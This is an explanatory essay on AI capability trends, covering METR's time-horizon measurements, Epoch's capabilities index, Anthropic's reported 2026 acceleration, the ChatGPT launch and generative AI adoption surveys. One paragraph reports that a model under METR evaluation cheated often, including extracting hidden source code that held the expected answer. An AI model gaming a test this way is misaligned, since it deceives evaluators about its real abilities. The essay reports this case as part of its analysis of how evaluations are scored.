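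The Stanford result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Wei's group had itself raised the possibility that exact matching hides gradual improvement. The result is good evidence that a forecaster with a finer score could often have seen an ability coming, but it isn't evidence that the ability became useful gradually. Wei later answered that someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38 and has no use for a nearly right answer. Similarly, a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run at all. Some thresholds also remain with a finer score. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when scored continuously.

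Work since 2025 has moved the argument away from scoring rules. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting weights, on artificial tasks that required handling longer inputs than the training examples. Most copies tended either to learn the task or to fail at it, with few in between. As the models grew, the proportion of successful copies rose smoothly. A developer who trained only one model of each size would see failures and then a success, which would look like a threshold but be partly luck. On this account, individual models do jump in capability, but the probability of a jump changes gradually with size. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), object to the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a simpler description of the whole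 replaces a detailed description of the parts, and an abrupt change in a score does not prove that this has happened inside a network.

Users can also see a sudden jump in capability between products even if it rises continuously with scale. Companies increase training compute by large factors between models, as OpenAI did from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and release only some of the sizes they train, so a steep but continuous rise can fall entirely between two products.

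### How long a task a model can complete

For progress over calendar time, the most widely cited series comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

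P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

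METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and remeasured 14 of the models. The horizon has grown exponentially throughout, and the doubling time is shorter when calculated from a later starting date.

| Models released from | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
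| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the years before 2023, both columns use the older measurements. On the new tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 5 hours 20 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post based on the same data, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

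Some of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes growth look faster even though the models are the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, though it considers the new set better. The confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days on the old tasks, 107 to 161 on the new). Growth on the older tasks also sped up after 2023 and again after 2024.

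Nothing in this series would come near the ten years of progress in one jump that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. At the 2019 rate, ten years of progress is between 18 and 19 doublings, or a factor of about 400,000. If one model could do one-hour tasks, the next would have to do tasks that take a person 200 working years. Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress suits slow trends such as the size of ships. In a field that already moves this fast, even a very large jump would equal only a few years of earlier progress.

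The latest measurements are the least reliable. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By early 2026 the best models could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show the limit of their ability. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In April the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

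When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Here too, whether capability appears to have jumped can depend on the scoring rule, and in this case no finer score exists to settle the question.

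Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR's researchers had already listed several ways the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, hardly any task penalizes mistakes, and nobody else is involved. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as an employee would.

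These objections weaken the horizon as a measure of whether a model can do tasks that take a person two hours or eight, but they affect the trend much less. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and too few of the long tasks have been timed to rule one out. The choice of statistical method seems less of a concern. METR (2026) considered alternatives, such as letting a task's difficulty for a model differ from the time a person needs, and thought them fairly unlikely to push the estimates outside the existing intervals.

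### Epoch's index and the change of slope in 2024

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to give a long trend. Early models all score near zero on it, later ones all score near the top, and only the stretch in between is informative. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing. In the version Epoch used for its mathematics index, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

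P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ the question's difficulty and aⱼ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is two units better succeeds 88% of the time. Since two models can be compared if they share some questions, a chain of overlapping tests can link GPT-3.5 to systems that find GPT-3.5's tests trivial. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In late 2025 it estimated that the best score had risen by roughly 8 points a year until April 2024 and by roughly 15 a year afterwards.

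Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly on four series: the capabilities index, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

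A single straight line fit the first three poorly. A pair of lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" or "thinking" models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. This is a jump in the everyday sense as well as a change of slope, and both coincide with a change in method. Epoch cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including how much computing the models used per answer and how heavily developers trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well.

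WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each problem and has no outside tools, and developers have not trained for such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up in it. But the three series that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have concentrated their training. Progress may have sped up less in writing, law or management, but no comparable series covers those fields.

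Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such graph can answer the question. A claim about jumps or acceleration compares the sizes of gains, so it requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. Test scores may rank models correctly and still misrepresent the gaps between them. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats points as a quantity of intelligence. It is less serious for the narrower claim that several differently built scales bent upwards at about the same time, because distortion could explain that only if it affected each scale at the same place. However, the scales are not fully independent, since they draw on similar kinds of task.

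A total can also speed up while each of its parts grows steadily, because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, each fairly steadily, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, a graph of the industry's best score can steepen when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Data from a single company avoid this problem.

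### Anthropic's models in 2026

Anthropic tracks its own models on a variant of Epoch's index. The best score rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April, scored about 5.8 points above that trend. By AI Impacts' formula, the gap equals a little over five months of progress at the earlier rate. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was weaker than Mythos Preview and scored close to the old trend, so it was hard to tell whether Mythos Preview was a single step or the start of a steeper trend.

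METR examined this question inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

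The main public evidence is the company's index, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier company estimate, which did not include the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise rose at an unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models make this reading untenable.

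METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to this use, though the estimate was very uncertain. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

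Employees reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the strongest internal model said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who finishes in an hour what used to take 12 may still have to wait for a training run.

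METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, which may exaggerate the general improvement, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But some rates had recently increased again, and more automation of research could speed up progress further. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this judgement, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

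Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR was allowed to say that it had seen more and that redactions affected its findings. It also disclosed, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Readers can therefore judge the 1.9 on its merits, but have to take the 80% largely on METR's authority. The study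 covers only one company, so it does not show whether the industry as a whole sped up by as much.

### Continuous and fast

None of these series contains a jump on the scale of the atomic bomb. The writer Scott Alexander, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, has warned against taking comfort from that. The project's comparison with Mount Everest goes back to a 2023 essay of his, which said that one wouldn't want to ski down the mountain even if its face is continuous. The essay discussed a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to practically all of it in about three years, with no break in the curve.

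METR's doubling times illustrate the same point. If the best model can handle one-hour tasks and horizons double every 196 days, the best model two years later can handle tasks of about 13 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, it can handle tasks of about 300 hours, nearly two months of full-time work. Both curves are smooth, and AI Impacts' formula gives each a discontinuity of zero, but a government that needs two years to pass a law would face a very different technology by the time it finished.

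Narayanan and Kapoor would not dispute the arithmetic, but they argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which is a poor guide to how useful a system is in people's work. METR's own research gives them some support. In a follow-up study, its researchers found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks whether it passes the tests. Agents also did worse on messier tasks. The horizon might double while the share of real jobs a firm can hand over barely changes.

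The reply is weaker for AI research itself. If METR is right about Anthropic, the models were useful enough to change the output of at least one organisation, although the evidence for that is again benchmark scores. Anthropic is also about as favourable a case as there is, with expert users, plenty of computing power and many tasks that a program can check, so it would be rash to expect the same doubling in a hospital.

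Usefulness can jump even when capability improves smoothly. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the job in only about one of nine attempts, too rarely to rely on. At 99% it succeeds about nine times in ten. Exact matching, the scoring rule that Schaeffer's group blamed for false jumps, is the right rule for such a job. An employer could go from no use to heavy use within a year or two of steady improvement.

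The absence of large jumps makes it unlikely that a model will be thousands of times more capable than its predecessor on a measure that people were already tracking. It also makes recent scores somewhat useful for predicting the next six months, but only for people who can see them. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models in METR's data between July and October 2026. The company saw capability rise steadily from one model to the next, but if it releases only the last of them, the public will get all that progress at once.

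## The ChatGPT launch as a test of invention against popularisation

OpenAI's models improved largely out of public view during 2022, and on 30 November the company released one of them to everyone as ChatGPT. Within five days a million people had tried it, although the underlying model differed little from those developers could already pay to use. Invention and popularisation usually happen together, but here they were far enough apart to compare.

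| Date | What OpenAI had | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Developers, at first from a waiting list |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions | Developers |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 finishes its basic training | Developers, in several versions |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes its basic training | Mainly OpenAI's own staff |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003, a newly tuned GPT-3.5 | Developers |
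| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, a GPT-3.5 tuned for conversation | Anyone with a free account |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 goes on release | Paying users and developers |

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's builders for the MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, and they described it similarly. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was easier to access and use.

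Leike's "almost a year" is true of the basic models but less so of their tuning. VentureBeat reported at the launch that text-davinci-002, the earlier available model, had learned from answers written by people and from highly scored samples of model output. Its successor, text-davinci-003, had full training on human feedback and reached developers only two days before ChatGPT. Whether the model "changed little" therefore depends on how much difference that last stage of training makes.

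### How training on human feedback works

A model trained only to predict the next word continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives an example in which the prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 replied with three more story requests, which could plausibly come next in a list of writing exercises.

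OpenAI tuned GPT-3 in three steps, with help from about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their answers. The model learned to predict the answers word by word, as it had done earlier with web pages.

In the second step, the model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt and a contractor ranked them. Ranking is quicker than writing, and nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs in which one answer beats the other. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its error on one pair is

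−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred. The curve σ is the one behind Epoch's index, so a lead of two points again means 88%, here the chance that a person would prefer y₁, and the error is about 0.13. If it has the two answers the wrong way round by the same margin, the error is 2.13.

Third, the model answered about 31,000 prompts with nobody rating the results. The reward model scored each answer, and a trial-and-error procedure, reinforcement learning, adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tried to raise was

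r(x, y) − β log(P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))

P_old is the probability that the model gave to the answer after the first step, and P_new is the probability it gives now. The second term penalises moving far from the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly. Ouyang's group also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, because without it the tuned model got worse at several standard tests.

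None of this was new in 2022. The 2017 work on simulated robots and video games had used the same idea, and Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* records that OpenAI published research on tuning GPT-2 with human preferences in September 2019. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Liam Fedus, who helped build ChatGPT, told Heaven that this data had a big positive effect. OpenAI's launch post illustrates the difference with an example the company chose, a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described a happy visit, while ChatGPT's pointed out that Columbus died in 1506.

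### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

InstructGPT came in several sizes, and the contractors preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. For the largest model, the first and third steps of the tuning took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

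GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with well-chosen examples. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening, and with the one they chose, the share of comparisons in which InstructGPT's output was preferred fell from 85% to 71%. A skilled user could therefore already get some of the improvement from GPT-3, but tuning gave all of it to people who didn't know that prompts needed examples.

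Ouyang and colleagues also compared the full method with the first step alone, and the contractors preferred the full method about 73% of the time. This comes closest to measuring what developers lacked until 28 November, but it probably overstates the gap, because text-davinci-002 had learned from highly scored samples as well as from demonstrations. The improvement is noticeable, but it would hardly explain by itself why millions of people began using ChatGPT.

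The change barely showed in standard test scores. InstructGPT remained slightly behind GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation even after the researchers mixed in the extra training. This is partly because such tests cover tasks that a program can mark, like classification and question answering, and these two made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. An index built from benchmark scores, like Epoch's, could therefore fail to reflect an improvement that users noticed at once. Schulman's remark about benchmarks is accurate, but it's weaker evidence than it sounds that nothing important had changed.

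The contractors' preferences are a limited measure of quality. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People who had taken no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at a similar rate, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. But a preferred answer can still be wrong. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. On tasks where the answer should use only the material supplied, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

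By this evidence the large step in usability came with InstructGPT in January 2022, and the public took almost no notice.

### Chatbots that did not take off

Other companies had comparable systems in 2022. *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* (Carpenter, 2023) describes two from Meta. BlenderBot 3, released that summer, sometimes produced incoherent text, offensive remarks or conspiracy theories, and the press criticised it harshly. Galactica, a language model for science, appeared in November, about two weeks before ChatGPT. Its answers were biased and often false, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

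| System | Free to the public? | Built for conversation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | No | Developers used it |
| BlenderBot 3 | Yes, in the US | Yes | Bad press, little use |
| Galactica | Yes | No | Meta withdrew it after three days |
| LaMDA (Google) | No | Yes | Google held it back |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |

Price mattered, but the two Meta systems were also free, so price alone cannot explain ChatGPT's success. Alan Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, notes that GPT-3 took about two years to gather a million users and ChatGPT took five days. For much of those two years OpenAI was admitting developers from a waiting list, so this popular comparison is weak evidence of how many people would have liked to try GPT-3. Few start-ups could have afforded to give ChatGPT away. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reports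 Altman's figure of "single-digit cents" in computing costs for each chat, which probably came to many millions of dollars a month. OpenAI had projected revenue of under $30 million and a loss of $544.5 million for the whole of 2022.

The chat format does not fully explain ChatGPT's success either, because BlenderBot had it too. But it does make an unreliable model more useful because, as Schulman argued, users can get what they want by going back and forth. If the first reply and each correction have a one-in-two chance of success, a user will get a good enough reply within three attempts about seven times in eight. This works only if the model can use the corrections, so the benefit of the format still depends on the quality of the replies.

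The most obvious remaining difference between BlenderBot and ChatGPT is quality. Size does not explain it, since BlenderBot's largest version had as many weights as GPT-3. Carpenter thinks ChatGPT had reached "a certain threshold of reliability". Its refusals probably helped too. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many requests through its training on human preferences. This would have prevented some of the kind of offensive replies that turned the press against BlenderBot, though users soon found ways around the refusals.

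Galactica is a harder case, because ChatGPT's best-known fault was also stating invented facts confidently. OpenAI's launch post listed this first among the limitations. But the two companies had promised different things. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, for whom a made-up reference is close to disqualifying, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as an early preview and asked people to report problems. Agarwal noticed the same thing when Microsoft and Google released search chatbots a few months later, and a single factual error became a major embarrassment. How much error the public tolerates seems to depend on what it thinks the product is for.

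Some companies also had chatbots that they kept to themselves. Outsiders knew of Google's LaMDA mostly through Blake Lemoine, a Google researcher who came to believe that it was sentient. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentions Sparrow, which Google's sister company DeepMind had also trained on human feedback. A commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* reports that Anthropic had trained an "extremely similar" conversational agent long before and deliberately used it only for research. This is decent evidence that several laboratories had invented this kind of system by 2022, but it doesn't show whether the public would have liked LaMDA or been put off by it, as people were by BlenderBot.

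The commenters on that transcript disagreed about the cause of the boom. One attributed it to OpenAI releasing ChatGPT free to everyone, and another blamed the InstructGPT research for making the product possible so early. I read the comparison as showing that ChatGPT was the first to combine a tolerable model, a free account, a chat window and a company willing to take the risk. The table covers too few systems to rank these factors by importance.

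### LeCun's remark and the replies

In January 2023 Yann LeCun told reporters and executives on a video call that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques, though it was well put together. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories. According to Popular Science, he said that Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models.

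LeCun was right about the techniques. Every major component had been published years earlier, and The Decoder agreed that ChatGPT put existing methods behind a new interface. His claim about other laboratories is weaker. Anthropic and Google did release their own chatbots in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which would have been difficult if OpenAI had relied on secret methods. But LeCun was judging OpenAI by its public model, when the company had already had GPT-4 internally since August 2022.

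Popular Science accepted LeCun's point but asked where the rivals' products were. LeCun's answer, which Carpenter and Digital Trends both report in part, was that Google and Meta had more reputation to lose if a chatbot spread falsehoods or abuse. He had an interest in this explanation because he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had two failed releases in six months. The explanation is still plausible, and it would mean that the timing of the boom depended on companies' willingness to take risks rather than on research.

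Carpenter called the remark "only half the story", because companies with much the same technology will succeed or fail on whether people can use it. This is again Schumpeter's distinction between invention and innovation. But Carpenter concedes a little too much to LeCun by treating usability as separate from the underlying technology. Much of what made ChatGPT usable came from changing the model's weights, and the InstructGPT results show that, in raters' judgment, this made more difference to the answers than a hundredfold increase in size. LeCun objected that human feedback merely reduces the most frequent mistakes without fixing the cause. Ouyang's figures support him, since InstructGPT still invented information in about a fifth of those tasks. But halving the errors can decide whether a person comes back the next day, and a technique that researchers have known for years can be new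 to almost everyone it affects.

### Interested witnesses

Most of what is known about the launch comes from people with a stake in it, and their accounts are not entirely consistent. In the January 2023 interview, Altman said that the model had been available for about ten months, that OpenAI had kept telling people to build a chat product on it, and that nobody quite did. A commenter on the transcript objected that OpenAI's rules had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If so, the lack of a rival product is poor evidence that outsiders lacked the idea.

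Two years later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman put more emphasis on the models. He said OpenAI had thought about a chatbot since before it offered GPT-3 to developers, but had held off because the models were not good enough. Developers were already chatting with the models on a test page, which suggested there was demand. Both accounts can be true, but the missing piece is a product in the earlier one and partly a better model in the later one, and that difference is the point in dispute.

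The testers are another example. Fedus and Schulman told Heaven in 2023 that the trial had gone well and given them confidence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that year that testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he added that the company had been paying about 200 of them to use it. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on specialised ones, and returned to it in November after those failed to catch on.

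The witnesses do agree that they did not foresee ChatGPT's popularity, and this is more believable because it does not flatter them. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). Brockman attributes the low expectations to the staff having grown used to GPT-4, which made GPT-3.5 look hopeless to them. They knew the methods, benchmark scores and unreleased models better than anyone, but could not predict from these how the public would react.

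Hindsight affects the comparisons too. Kahn likens the launch to Netscape Navigator in 1994, which brought the web to a wide public four years after the first browser, and to the iPod and the iPhone. All three are famous because they succeeded. A fair comparison would also include well-designed products that brought an existing technology to the public and failed, but nobody keeps a list of them.

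A proper test would have given the same model to randomly chosen groups, some with a chat window and some with a blank page, some free and some for a fee, and compared how many people in each group came back. OpenAI ran no such test, and the closest substitute is its original plan for the launch. Altman says the company had meant to introduce the chatbot together with GPT-4, then expected in January 2023, and that he argued for separating them because launching both at once would be too great a shock. If he had lost that argument, the boom would probably have started a few months later, and almost everyone would have attributed it to the new model.

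## Surveys of adoption and comparisons with electricity, computers and the internet

### A questionnaire from 1984

In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first full nationally representative survey of how Americans used generative AI at work and at home. They took their questions from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to which the government had added a few questions about computers in October 1984. One of these was "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they replaced "a computer" with "Generative AI" and kept the rest nearly unchanged so that they could compare the two technologies at a similar age.

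Each wave reaches about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64, from a commercial panel whose members answer online surveys for money. Such people may be unusually fond of computers. The economists weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, employment and other traits. They also compared one result with a survey by the Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The economists got 29% for August and November. A somewhat higher figure would be expected by then, so the online panel does not seem to have inflated the count.

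The final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in January 2026, estimates that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, and that 27% of those with jobs had used it for work in the previous week. Most commentators quote earlier drafts, which gave lower figures. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put use in August 2024 at 39.4%, but the revised estimate for that month is 44.6%. That revision is larger than the growth over the following six months, so a difference of a few points between two surveys means little.

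The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. The St. Louis Federal Reserve publishes the results in its FRED database as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Wave | Adults 18–64 who use it at all | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
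| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Other surveys found somewhat different levels of use. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of all adults had used an AI platform in the past week, more than the economists found for any use at all. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes a February 2026 Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, which found that half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023.

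### Where the clock starts

Bick and colleagues compared the adoption of generative AI, the personal computer (PC) and the internet by counting the years since each technology's first mass-market product. They started from the IBM PC of August 1981 for the PC and the launch of ChatGPT for generative AI. For the internet, they started from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its own network and commercial traffic took over. About 45% of Americans used generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for PCs after three.

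The economists acknowledge that their starting dates are matters of judgement. They date the PC from 1981, when the IBM PC went on sale, because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. But three popular home computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then, PCs took seven years to reach 20% adoption. The economists also disclose that they based the dates partly on answers from ChatGPT, which is itself part of the comparison.

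Measuring from the invention instead of the product changes the comparison much more. The table uses the same survey results with this earlier starting point.

| Clock starts at | PC, to 20% | Internet, to 20% | Generative AI, to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | 3 years (1981) | 2 years (1995) | 2 years (2022) |
| First version of the core technology | 13 years (microprocessor, 1971) | 28 years (ARPANET, 1969) | 7 years (transformer, 2017) |
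| First demonstration of the principle | 39 years (electronic computer, 1945) | about 35 years (packet switching, early 1960s) | 76 years (Shannon's samples, 1948) |

Generative AI is the fastest or level with the internet in the first row, clearly the fastest in the second, and by far the slowest in the third. The second row seems the fairest to me, but it treats the transformer as the counterpart of the microprocessor. Starting from the neural language model of 2000 instead would give 24 years. Comparisons across rows, such as AI's seventy years against the PC's three, are meaningless. The AI figures are also upper limits, because nobody measured when use passed 20%.

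One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the start and measure how fast use grew between two surveys. Internet use went from 20% to 60% in five years, or 8 percentage points a year. PC use went from 20% to 70% in 19 years, or 2.6 points a year. Generative AI use went from 44.6% to 61.8% in 21 months, or 9.8 points a year. So it has spread a little faster than the internet did and nearly four times as fast as the PC. This is good evidence that public use rose quickly, though the lead over the internet is much smaller than it looks on a graph that starts at ChatGPT.

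Most of generative AI's lead over the PC comes from use outside work. In the economists' February 2025 draft, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25% for PCs after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. The published version, which uses revised data, finds that AI adoption was somewhat faster at work too. Home computers were expensive in 1984, while ChatGPT is free to try. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024), Deming offered another reason, which he called informed speculation: people already had computers and internet connections. If he is right, generative AI spread quickly partly because the slow and costly process of getting people computers and internet access had already happened.

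Early users of generative AI also resembled early users of computers. About 40% of workers with a university degree used computers in 1984 and generative AI in 2024, compared with about 20% of other workers. Use of both technologies rose with income until roughly the 80th percentile and then fell. The gender gap reversed, however, with women more likely to use computers because so many of them were secretaries, and men more likely to use generative AI.

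### Having used it and using it heavily

In the essay that started the "normal technology" debate, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure. They reasoned that a count of users leaves out the price of a PC and the hours people spend with each technology. oliviahelens quotes the passage as an example of what is wrong with their view.

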